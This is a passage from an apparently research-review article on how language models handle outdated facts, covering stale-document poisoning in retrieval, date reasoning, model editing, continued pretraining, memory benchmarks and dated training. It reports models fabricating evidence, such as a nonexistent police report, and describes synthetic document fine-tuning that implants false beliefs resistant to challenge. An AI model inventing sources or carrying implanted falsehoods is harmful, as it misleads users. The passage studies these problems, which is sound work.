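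The neutral rates are the fairer measure of the models' judgment, since a model that obeys an instruction to follow a document is doing what the operator asked. But that instruction is useful to operators because it helps an outdated model accept new information. When the researchers supplied current documents with the same instruction, six open models corrected at least 97% of their errors on the medical questions and lost none of their right answers. The drawback is that a model given this instruction may also accept an outdated document that it would otherwise have rejected.

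Larger models did not reliably resist poisoning. The next table gives the share of poisoned answers from models prompted to follow the document.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, gave the current answer to nearly all the questions from memory, but a single outdated document still reversed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. None of the reversals concerned officeholders or alliances. Outdated pages on those subjects are at least as common as outdated medical pages, though, because every notice Ana Ruiz signed stays on the web after she leaves.

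### Changing only the date

A date on a page is useful only if the model can work out whether the page still applied at the time of the question. To test whether models can do this, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old rule ended. They kept the old document, the question and the two possible answers the same, and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, using one date when the rule was still in force and one after it had ended. A model that tracks whether the rule still applies should choose the old answer on the earlier date and the new answer on the later one.

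Each model's score was how often it chose the old answer while the rule was valid, minus how often it chose that answer afterwards. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the date made no difference. Two further versions of the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
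|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the two large models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, switched answers in only 6 or 7 of the 50 cases. When it gave the end of the validity interval, Qwen switched in all 50, and Llama switched in 47 or 50 depending on the format.

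When the prompt states the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. When the prompt gives other dates but not the end date, the model also has to know when the rule ended, and it cannot work this out by reasoning if the change came after its training text. A model could still reasonably have trusted a document less as it aged, in line with the hazard rate of that kind of rule, but the test did not let it answer that the rule might have changed. The results therefore show that large models can use a validity interval when they have one, but show much less about whether they could work out that a page has expired without one.

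Web pages seldom give the period during which a fact is true. A notice from 2023 can't show that the mayor who signed it left office in May 2025. A retrieval system could fill this gap by attaching Wikidata's dates for office holders to the pages it finds.

### Swapping the date inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues then studied how the date in a question affects the answer. They ran a large model on two prompts that differed only in that date, and copied the model's internal numbers for the date from one run into the other. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores a model gives possible next words before turning them into probabilities.

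Copying the earlier question date into the later prompt shifted the balance towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5 72B and 7.82 in Llama 3.1 70B. The same swap at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, shifted it by no more than 0.04. This shows that the date of the question drives the change. But the large shifts come from a swap at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text. Swapping there is nearly the same as retyping the date in the prompt, which shifts the balance by 23.07 and 7.78 logits, so the full transfer is unsurprising.

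The date's influence did not reach the position where the model produces its answer until later layers. About 75% of it had arrived by layer 39 in Llama, and about 80% by layer 63 in Qwen. The researchers traced part of this transfer to particular attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the text to another. The same heads also contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or decided whether a number passed a threshold, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare quantities rather than a special mechanism for expired facts. The tests covered at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already switched answers correctly.

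Recognising that a document is old does not guarantee that a model will discount it. In some cases, models labelled a document as superseded or uncertain and then followed it anyway. Some labels were also wrong. When asked whether individual medical recommendations were current, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones.

A system can instead try to remove old pages before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues ranked search results by relevance and recency, which lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit shrank when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. This is a weakness on the web, where sites often change a page without changing its date.

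### The cost of too little scepticism

A BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented claims, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, soon repeated them as true. This account comes from *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A model may have nothing in memory that contradicts a newly invented claim. It can then avoid repeating the claim only if it doubts the source, but the same doubt could lead it to reject an accurate report from an unfamiliar site.

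State-backed propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, according to the security publication Lawfare. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from a network of 167 websites that posed as local news outlets and served Russian interests. The chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their responses. NewsGuard's co-chief executive told Axios that the stories were "hardly obscure" (*Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda*, 2024).

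A model can also invent evidence for a false claim. Given a false claim from the Chinese benchmark that a butcher had killed 12 people in Jilin province, one model confirmed it and cited a police report that did not exist. When Guo and colleagues reworded claims of this kind as questions, GPT-4o invented supporting details in only 14% of its answers, and more often reasoned about the claim or responded that it did not know.

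The August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, in which chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda, suggests that such scepticism has improved. Huo reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse but still disputed the propaganda more often than not. The 2024 audit used different stories, so comparing it with this test can't show how much of the change is due to better models.

Both tests used only false stories, so a chatbot that denied everything would have earned a perfect score. ChatGPT's reply about Maduro, with its warning about sensational headlines, would have looked excellent if the story had been false. A fair test of scepticism would include true but surprising reports from the same week and count denying them as an error too. PAVE's margin does something similar for ordinary claims.

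### Three policies for choosing a source

Designers of retrieval systems can choose from three broad policies. The simplest is always to trust the document. This suits a company that controls its files and keeps them current, and it fits the usual purpose of retrieval, which is to supply what the model doesn't know. Some methods amplify the document's influence by comparing the model's predictions with and without it, then pushing the answer further in the document's direction.

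The second policy is to trust whichever source the model is more confident in. Sun, Shang and colleagues propose a version that samples the model's verdict five times from memory and five times with the evidence, then prefers the source that gives more consistent results. It beat the eight existing methods on four of the six models they compared. Its accuracy, averaged over true and false evidence, was only 57% to 63%, on a task where random guessing would get 50%.

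Consistency is also a poor guide to whether a belief is current, since a model can repeat an outdated name just as consistently as a current one. An unfamiliar name in a new document might make the model's answers less consistent, and the method would then select the outdated name.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue for a third policy, in which the system carries an explicit prior: an estimate π of how often documents from its source are right. They show that any rule which ignores π must do badly somewhere. Suppose a system earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. If it always follows the document, its average score is

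π × 1 + (1 − π) × (−1) = 2π − 1

A system that always answers from a memory that is right 60% of the time scores 0.2, whatever the documents are like. Always following the document scores 0.8 when π is 0.9 and −0.5 when π is 0.25. The two rules score the same when π is 0.6, so a system with access to π can follow the document above that point and answer from memory below it.

More generally, the score of any fixed rule is a straight line in π, and the best achievable score is a curve that never falls below any of these lines. A fixed rule can match the best score for some values of π, but it scores lower wherever a different choice would be better.

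Pham Van and Tran's second argument is about methods that adjust to how much memory and document disagree. A large disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong. They checked this with AdaCAD, a method that amplifies the document more when the disagreement is larger. When Llama 3.1 8B read a wrong document, the average weight was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was wrong, so the weight carried almost no information about which source to believe. On questions that Llama could answer from memory, AdaCAD gave wrong answers with 70% of the wrong documents, compared with 20% for plain prompting.

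### Giving the system a prior

Pham Van and Tran supply the missing information by having the model write down facts from memory before it answers, once normally and five times with some randomness. Facts that recur across these notes count as better supported. A small trained network estimates how reliable each note is, and the model then reports what is in the document, what is in its own memory and how the two relate. Finally, a selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right and chooses the most probable one only if its probability is above 50%.

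The prior enters at this last step. The selector was trained on data in which a quarter of the documents were right, so the odds of any answer taken from a document have to change when the true share is different. For a new prior π, the system multiplies those odds by

[π / (1 − π)] ÷ [0.25 / 0.75]

An answer's probability would rise from the selector's estimate of 50% to about 96% in a deployment where 90% of documents are right, because the odds grow by a factor of 27.

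Each test question came with a set of facts that was correct, wrong or incomplete, or with a correct set and a wrong set together. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B, against 29.4 for the best existing method, and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, against 27.5. When right and wrong documents were mixed, it never did significantly worse than the best existing method, whatever the proportions.

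In these tests the researchers gave the system the true value of π, which an operator would have to estimate. The system also did less well on outside data. On a benchmark where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the Llama version scored −29.1. That beat several rivals, but a method that ignored the documents and declined to answer 62% of the questions scored −9.5. On questions about housing law, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the Qwen version scored 2.0 and plain prompting scored 11.4. Setting π to 0.99, which in effect told the system to trust the document, raised the Qwen version's score to 8.8.

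The housing result matters most for outdated beliefs. When a change is missing from a model's training data, the model's memory is no help in judging reports of it, and notes that recur in all six samples may just repeat the old name. A single π also treats every document in a deployment alike. But a council's website deserves more trust than an anonymous blog, and a page from this week deserves more than one from 2023. The same goes for notes that an assistant has saved from earlier conversations.

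A model also needs a prior for how likely its memory is to be right, and that prior should fall with time since the training cutoff. Suppose council notices name the right mayor 95% of the time, and a model's 18-month-old belief has a 69% chance of still being right, given the hazard rate of 0.25 a year. If the two sources disagree and their errors are independent, the notice has about an 86% chance of being right by Bayes' rule. A model that took its memory to be 99% reliable would give the same notice only a 16% chance.

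## Changing a belief and everything that depends on it

A model that accepts the council notice has to change one belief about the town, that Ana Ruiz is mayor. A change of national government affects many more beliefs. Suppose Eva Lind of the Labour Party wins an election in Norland, an invented country, and replaces Tomas Berg of the Centre Party as prime minister. A model that learns this has to reconsider other beliefs about Norland.

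| Statement | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| Berg is a former prime minister | Certain |
| The prime minister belongs to the Labour Party | Certain |
| Berg's finance minister has left office | Much likelier |
| The climate ministry has a new name | Likelier |
| Norland will leave its defence pact, which Lind opposed | Likelier |
| Norland belongs to the pact today | Unchanged until it withdraws |
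| Berg was prime minister last year | Unchanged |
| Norland's capital is the same city as before | Unchanged |

The model can reach the certain conclusions just by combining Lind's victory with facts it already has, such as Lind's party. The merely likely ones require an estimate, and a model can infer too little, by leaving the old finance minister in office, or too much, by stating that Norland has left the pact. A model can also infer the cause from its effects. An article that names a new finance minister is evidence that the government has changed, which a model misses if it treats each change as unrelated to the others.

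Researchers have mostly tested the certain and unchanged kinds of statement, because those have a single right answer.

### Editing a single association

In weight editing, which van Adrichem and colleagues used to change a model's stated year, the editor describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, here Norland, prime minister and Berg. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT first find the layers where the model retrieves the fact. In such a layer, a list of numbers k represents the subject, and the model multiplies it by the layer's weights W to get an output that helps produce the answer. The editor works out which output v would make the model answer "Lind", then looks for a small change Δ to the weights such that

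(W + Δ)k = v

The equation covers only k. The question "What office does Eva Lind hold?" has a different subject, and therefore a different list of numbers, so the edit may not change its answer. The edit can also change other facts by accident. In the simplest kind of edit, a fact whose list has a 30% overlap with k receives 30% of the change, whether or not it should change. AlphaEdit, a later method, limits this damage by allowing only changes that don't affect a sample of facts the editor wants to keep.

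*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that model editing counts as revising a belief. Ordinary training never teaches a model to adjust its other beliefs when one changes. Editing uses much the same kind of optimisation, so it cannot rely on the model having that skill.

### What happens to linked facts

Researchers use the term "ripple effects" for the effects of an edit on other facts. The first benchmark for them, RippleEdits, dates from 2023. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), it contains about 5,000 edits, each with 10 to 15 questions about linked facts. Methods that changed the model's weights got less than half of the linked facts right, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Edits to facts about well-known subjects carried over to linked facts less well. The survey attributes this to the model's stronger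 prior knowledge of such subjects, which include heads of government.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer methods in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. These are some of their results for Llama 3 8B, as percentages.

| Method | Edited fact | Reasoning from the edit | Other facts about the subject kept | Other valid answers kept |
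|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96 | 37 | 36 | 36 |
| MEMIT | 95 | 39 | 44 | 38 |
| AlphaEdit | 99 | 43 | 56 | 41 |
| SAKE | 99 | 49 | 59 | 50 |
| JNO (new) | 96 | 58 | 72 | 64 |

The last column matters for alliances, because an edit that adds one ally should not remove the others.

In a separate analysis of five methods on an older model, GPT-J, 63% of the linked facts that should have changed did, but so did 65% of the facts that the model had previously got right and that should have stayed the same. These unwanted changes were more common among facts whose internal representations were close to that of the edited fact, as the overlap would predict. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) points out that seemingly unrelated facts can also be close in this way, so checking only facts about the same subject can miss some of the harm.

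In the main test, the researchers made 839 edits to the same model, ten at a time, which made the test harder because damage could accumulate. But they also made it easier by giving every method a list of linked facts to change along with the main one. If a developer edited only the prime minister's name, the change would probably spread less to other facts.

JNO, the new method, plans the changes to all the listed facts together and rejects an edit if the plan looks likely to fail. It rejected about 4% of edits. Without those rejections, JNO scored 53% on reasoning, only three points above SAKE, but it was still clearly better at preserving other facts.

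### Stating a new fact without using it

Ordinary fine-tuning has the same weakness. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three models on new facts, such as that a person had become a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat 97–100% of these facts, and before the fine-tuning they could already state 86–91% of the follow-up facts, such as who Japan's head of state is. But they correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that required both, such as who is head of state of the person's country of citizenship. When the same kind of question relied on facts from their original training, they answered 51–55% correctly.

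To answer, the model must work out the person's country and then look up that country's leader. Shi found that the second lookup reads the country mainly from the middle layers, but fine-tuning has most of its effect near the output. In Qwen2.5 7B, the lookup finishes reading at layer 24 of 28. At that layer, the model's representation of "that person's country" was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and only 38% afterwards. So although the model had learned to write "Japan", the second lookup usually still used the old country.

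When Shi replaced that representation with the one the model forms when it reads the word "Japan", accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. A training method built on this idea, LEGIBLE, reached 62–71% on the full set. CaKE, which trains the model on practice questions that require reasoning, reached 27–34%, about the same as plain fine-tuning.

In these tests the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. A model allowed to reason first can write down "Japan" and then work out who leads Japan, splitting a two-step question into two simple ones. The weakness therefore matters most when a model judges something without writing out its reasoning, for example whether a minister's name in an article looks plausible.

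Better methods of writing facts into a model may also not be enough for someone new to public life. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that models failed to combine facts about people even when they recalled 97% of the separate facts. Adding pretraining text that combined such facts helped with new questions about the people in that text, but not with questions about anyone else. Shi's edits linked people to countries and other entities that the models had already learned well, whereas a model may have learned little about a surprise election winner beyond a name.

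### Continuing pretraining on newer text

A developer can resume pretraining on recent text instead of selecting facts to edit. Articles about Norland would mention Lind, the new ministers and the renamed ministry, so the model could learn the consequences without having to infer them. The risk is that the model forgets other things it has learned, because the training that stores new associations also disturbs old ones.

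Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, measured this trade-off with 114 collections of web pages, dated from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion weights on one collection at a time and tested each version on pages from earlier, current and later months. One remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes older text into each round of training. The table shows how far perplexity was above or below that of a reference model trained on the whole period (lower is better).

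| Training | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Half new text, half replay | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Using replay for half of the training removed nearly all the forgetting and made the model only slightly worse at current text. When the researchers also adjusted the weights less as the years went on, the model did nearly as well as a retrained one on text from earlier months and better on text from current and later months. This took 2.6 times less computation than retraining.

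The best mixture depended on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics questions, whose answers rarely go out of date, but made models worse at questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and at the documentation of PyTorch, a fast-changing software library. Perplexity on names in the changed parts of Wikipedia is the measure closest to relational beliefs. For the current month, it was 2.6% above the reference with new text only, 2.9% with half replay and 3.9% with equal amounts of text from every month. The differences are small but in the expected direction, since many replayed pages still name Berg as prime minister. This is one argument for marking training text with dates.

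Models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia text only after training on web pages collected years later. If a model is updated only once, soon after an election, too few web pages may therefore reflect the result.

Perplexity does not show which name a model would give if asked. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, asked six open models questions drawn from daily news, before and after further pretraining on pages from after their cutoffs. On questions about events after the cutoff, the average score rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, and five of the six models improved. On multiple-choice questions about those events, OLMo2-7B changed 11.8% of its answers from wrong to right and 6.0% from right to wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 5.2% and 2.1%.

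Across all the researchers' training runs, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of this loss is noise rather than forgetting, because a model that guesses at random on true-or-false questions will, on a second attempt, change an average of a quarter of its answers from wrong to right and another quarter from right to wrong.

Average scores on older events also rose for five of the six models. Öncel and colleagues attribute this mainly to accidental replay, because 60–70% of the addresses in a new web crawl had already appeared in an earlier one. General abilities hardly changed, and the gains persisted after supervised fine-tuning. The gains were modest, perhaps partly because the researchers had selected the training pages for educational value. News articles might have taught the models more about who holds which office.

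### Writing documents about a changed fact

A developer who doesn't want to wait for enough real pages can generate synthetic ones. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, in *Believe It or Not*. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim was true, for example that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

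To test whether the model reasoned from the claim, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it. In the baking example, it had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned model usually answered in line with the new claim, except when the claim was absurd. A model that had only read the claim in a persuasive system prompt often did too. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, even though the researchers had broken the description into single facts and edited each one.

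The methods differed more when someone challenged the model. The fine-tuned model generally maintained the claim when told that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training models on documents with the relevant claim in the prompt strengthened prompted beliefs more than a prompt alone. These beliefs were still weaker under repeated challenge than those from synthetic documents.

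These results are promising for updating an outdated model, but the political examples are an easier test than a real update. For events after the cutoff, Slocum and colleagues chose surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and trained the model to believe that they had not happened. The untrained model already tended to believe this, so the training had little to change. An update has to do the reverse and convince a model that a surprising event happened. Invented events from before the cutoff are a better comparison because they contradicted what the model had learned, and the method mostly succeeded with those.

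The descriptions also included some of each claim's implications, so the model may have learned part of the answers from the documents instead of working them out. For Norland, a developer would have to decide how the documents describe the defence pact. If the documents presented withdrawal as settled when it was only likely, the model might defend that mistake as firmly as it defended the wrong oven temperature.

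### When an assistant's own notes expire

Some assistants save information from earlier conversations and retrieve it later, so they can hold outdated beliefs outside their weights. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether models notice when new information implicitly invalidates an old memory. The benchmark has 400 scenarios with three questions each.

In a direct conflict, both pieces of information concern the same thing. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and months later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a knock-on conflict, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and later mentions having broken a leg. Language models wrote the scenarios and human experts checked them. The researchers placed the two conversations from each scenario in a history of unrelated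 ones, up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) long.

The three questions test different abilities:

- Recognition: "does the user still commute by cycling?"
- False premise: a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- Application: a request from the user for a commuting plan for the week, with no mention of the bicycle or the injury

Another language model graded whether each answer took account of the change, and its grades matched those of human judges 95.8% of the time. Each cell below gives the percentage of acceptable answers, first for direct conflicts and then for knock-on conflicts.

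| System | Recognition | False premise | Application | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 / 21.5 | 1 / 0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5 / 9 | 1.5 / 0 | 21.5 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
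| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 5 | 8 / 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Models that recognised a memory was out of date did not always act on the new situation. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of direct conflicts but adapted its advice in only 39%. Questions that assumed the old state misled every model much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the old memory as invalid in 92% of direct conflicts, but challenged questions that assumed the old state only 30% of the time.

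The scores make some of these failures look worse than they are. The question with the false premise is also the newest message, and someone who says that the user rides every day might know that the leg has healed. The best answer would still mention the injury and ask whether it has healed. Some knock-on conflicts are also only probable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later reports relentless dry heat and a bark scorpion in a boot. The model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away, but the user could be on a long trip. The benchmark sometimes treats a conclusion as certain when it is only "much likelier", in the terms of the Norland list.

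The newest models in the test came out in March 2026, so current ones may do better.

### Deciding what is current before answering

Adding a memory system did not usually help. Chao and colleagues tested five existing ones with GPT-4o mini, and only LightMem beat the plain model. LightMem retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the false-premise questions, but 99% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. When new information first arrived, LightMem found the conflicting old entry among its closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Both versions stayed in memory, and the old one usually ranked first when a question resembled it.

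CUPMEM, the researchers' proposed fix, resolves the conflict when the new information arrives rather than when someone asks a question. It searches for old entries about the same subject, entries in areas the change might affect, and a few other close matches. A language model then decides whether to keep each entry, mark it as outdated, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. When answering, the system uses outdated entries only as history and prevents questions from relying on them.

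With the same underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognition and false premises. On application, CUPMEM scored 32% for direct conflicts and 43% for knock-on ones, well above plain GPT-4o mini but below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. Marking an entry as outdated is evidently not enough for the model to work out what to recommend instead. CUPMEM also relies on a fixed list of life areas that the researchers wrote in advance.

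*PACMI* (2026), a later project on the same problem, tests longer chains, in which one memory supports a second, from which an assistant has inferred a third. Its 300 questions also cover the past, so an assistant that deletes every outdated entry would fail some of them. Similarly, a model should retain the fact that Berg was prime minister last year.

### From a user's life to a country's government

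STALE covers 104 attributes of a person, from bedtime to citizenship, but none concerns who governs a country or which states are allied. Its scores therefore don't estimate how often a model would mishandle news about Norland.

The direct part of a political change is probably easier than in the benchmark, because newspapers report that Lind has replaced Berg, whereas the benchmark excludes any statement that the old information no longer holds. The knock-on part is closer to the benchmark. An article about the election may not mention the finance minister, so the model has to infer that the minister has probably gone too. Connecting a broken leg with cycling takes only everyday knowledge, but judging whether ministers stay on until parliament approves a new cabinet, or whether a treaty binds the next government, requires knowledge of Norland's constitution.

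Political updates may be harder because of where the old belief is stored. In STALE, the old and new information both appear as text in the same conversation history or memory store. The belief that Berg is premier is in the model's weights, learned from years of articles, and no memory system can mark it as outdated there. CUPMEM's approach could work for notes about Norland that an assistant has saved, but not for a name the model supplies from its weights. For the saved notes, a developer could take the list of linked offices from a database such as Wikidata.

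The weakness for false premises seems most likely to carry over, because it depends on how a question is phrased rather than on its subject. A user who asks for help with a letter to Berg's finance minister assumes that the minister is still in office. A model could write the letter even if it would correctly answer a direct question about the change of government. But the model could look up the minister's name before it starts, because who holds the office is public information, unlike whether a particular user has moved house.

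## Training with dates, and telling a model the date

A 2022 article names Ana Ruiz as mayor of the invented town, and an article from late 2025 names Paul Meyer. Pretraining normally ignores publication dates, so a model trained on both articles gets conflicting statements about who the mayor is. Including each article's date would remove the conflict, because "Ruiz was mayor in 2022" and "Meyer was mayor in late 2025" are both true and will stay true.

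### A year in front of every sentence

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tested this idea on T5, a family of Google models. They took a million news articles from each year between 2010 and 2018, hid a name or date in each sentence and trained models to fill the gap. They trained one model with a prefix such as "year: 2014" on every sentence, another on the same sentences without the prefix, and a third system made up of nine separate models, one for each year.

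The test, TempLAMA, has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions built from Wikidata. They cover nine relations, including head of government, party membership, chair, head coach and owner. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Questions about 2010–2018 | Questions about 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
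| Year prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains are small. Individual answers show that they came from questions where the undated model often chose whoever had been most prominent in the news over the whole period. When asked who headed the British government in 2011, for example, it named Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the dated model named David Cameron. The prefix helped larger models more, adding 2.1 points for a model with 11 billion weights and nothing for one with 110 million.

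An article's date is only a rough guide to when its contents were true, since a 2018 article may describe events from 2011. But only about 4% of the sentences mentioned a year from the training period, so even a rough date added information to most of the others.

The improvement for 2019 and 2020 came from facts that had not changed. The dated model correctly kept Jerome Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, whereas the undated one went back to Janet Yellen. Dhingra and colleagues report that no model predicted the facts that did change. In one apparent exception, the dated model linked Nigel Farage to the new Brexit Party in 2019, but it may have learned this from T5's original training text, which included web pages collected in April 2019.

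No way of marking dates can give a model information about what happened after its training text ends. Two histories of the town could be identical up to that point, with Grace Osei becoming the next mayor in one and her rival in the other. Training would produce the same model in both cases, so it would give the same name and be wrong in at least one. The text may contain evidence that one candidate is likelier to win, or mention a scheduled handover, but otherwise the model needs newer information to name the mayor.

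A model can still learn how likely a change is. Dhingra and colleagues took answers that were correct for 2018 and moved the year in the question forward, as far as 2029. The confidence of the model trained with dates fell faster for answers that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for those that had not. They also wrote 86 questions about where things would be in future years. The model's uncertainty rose most for events that move every year, such as basketball's All-Star Game. For landmarks, which don't move, it stayed nearly flat until 2022 and then also rose.

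This is roughly how a model with sensible hazard rates would behave, at least for a few years. But 86 questions is a small sample, and the undated model also ranked the groups correctly. A model could also become less confident in an old name and still not believe a report that gives a new one.

Dates also made updating easier. When the researchers trained the dated model further on equal parts 2019 text and older text, it needed 10,000 steps to match a model retrained from scratch for 300,000. It also lost little of its knowledge of earlier years, because a new fact with a date attached doesn't have to replace the old one.

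### Moving a finished model to another year

Most existing models were trained without dates. Zhao and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can change such a model's default year, but how much it improves on a prompt depends on the target year. For answers correct in 2022, fine-tuning raised the largest LLaMa2 model's score from 17.2 to 27.9, while a prompt with the year and a few examples raised it to 27.4. For answers correct in 2021, the model scored 29.2 with fine-tuning and 25.9 with the prompt.

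A third version trained the model to begin each answer with the year of its latest information on the question. This version scored slightly lower for 2022, at 25.7, but gave the most answers that had been correct at some time. If the model names the right year, this version would suit the council notice best, because a reader who learns that the model's information dates from 2024 has a reason to check it.

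Another approach works directly on the weights. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of T5 on text from single years or months. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and θₜ the set after training on text from period t, the time vector is

τₜ = θₜ − θ₀

To get a model for a period between two others, they added a mixture of the two vectors to the original weights:

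θ₀ + ατⱼ + (1 − α)τₖ

Averaging the vectors for the first and last years improved results for the years between them. In classifying political affiliation, the average score rose from about 0.69 with either vector alone to 0.78, compared with 0.83 for models trained on the right year. Perplexity on news improved only from 13.84 to 13.77.

Averaging suits gradual changes, such as shifts in vocabulary, but an office changes hands on one day, and a mixture of "Ruiz" and "Meyer" does not show which day. Nylund and colleagues needed text from later years to cover those years, and plain extrapolation failed in Madaan and colleagues' tests.

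Researchers have since applied the idea in other ways. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) mixes time vectors in models that fetch documents, and the documents they fetch change smoothly from one period to the next. *TARDIS* (2025) adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights. Vectors for in-between periods reduced the damage from outdated training. Extrapolated vectors sometimes did better than vectors made from the right period and sometimes failed completely.

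### Models that stop at successive years

Researchers cannot fairly test whether a model would have predicted the events of 2022 if it was trained on text about them. Finance researchers have therefore trained series of models, each with a different cutoff year, and deliberately excluded later text. This exclusion also makes the models useful for studying outdated beliefs.

In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues released ChronoGPT-Instruct, with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Each underlying model starts from the previous year's weights and trains on the new year's text, as the same researchers describe in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). In one test, the prompt listed three US presidents with the years they took office and left the next name blank. The versions correctly named 67 of 83 presidents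 within their training periods and none after them.

Five of the 16 errors came from versions whose text ended in an election year and which failed to name the president who had just been elected. A few weeks of news about a result evidently had little influence, which may also explain why Gemini 3 treated Trump's second term as hypothetical. The other eleven errors were all about Barack Obama. The versions from 2010 to 2014 correctly named Obama as the president who took office in 2009, but every version from 2015 onwards answered George W. Bush, as the 2009 version had. The later versions may have lost the fact as they were trained on newer text, or they may have copied Bush's name from the list in the prompt.

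In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They drew even the example questions and answers for fine-tuning from each year's documents, so that fine-tuning could not reveal later events. When asked about Claude Code, a product released in 2025, the 2024 model invented an answer, so a strict cutoff does not teach a model that it has a cutoff.

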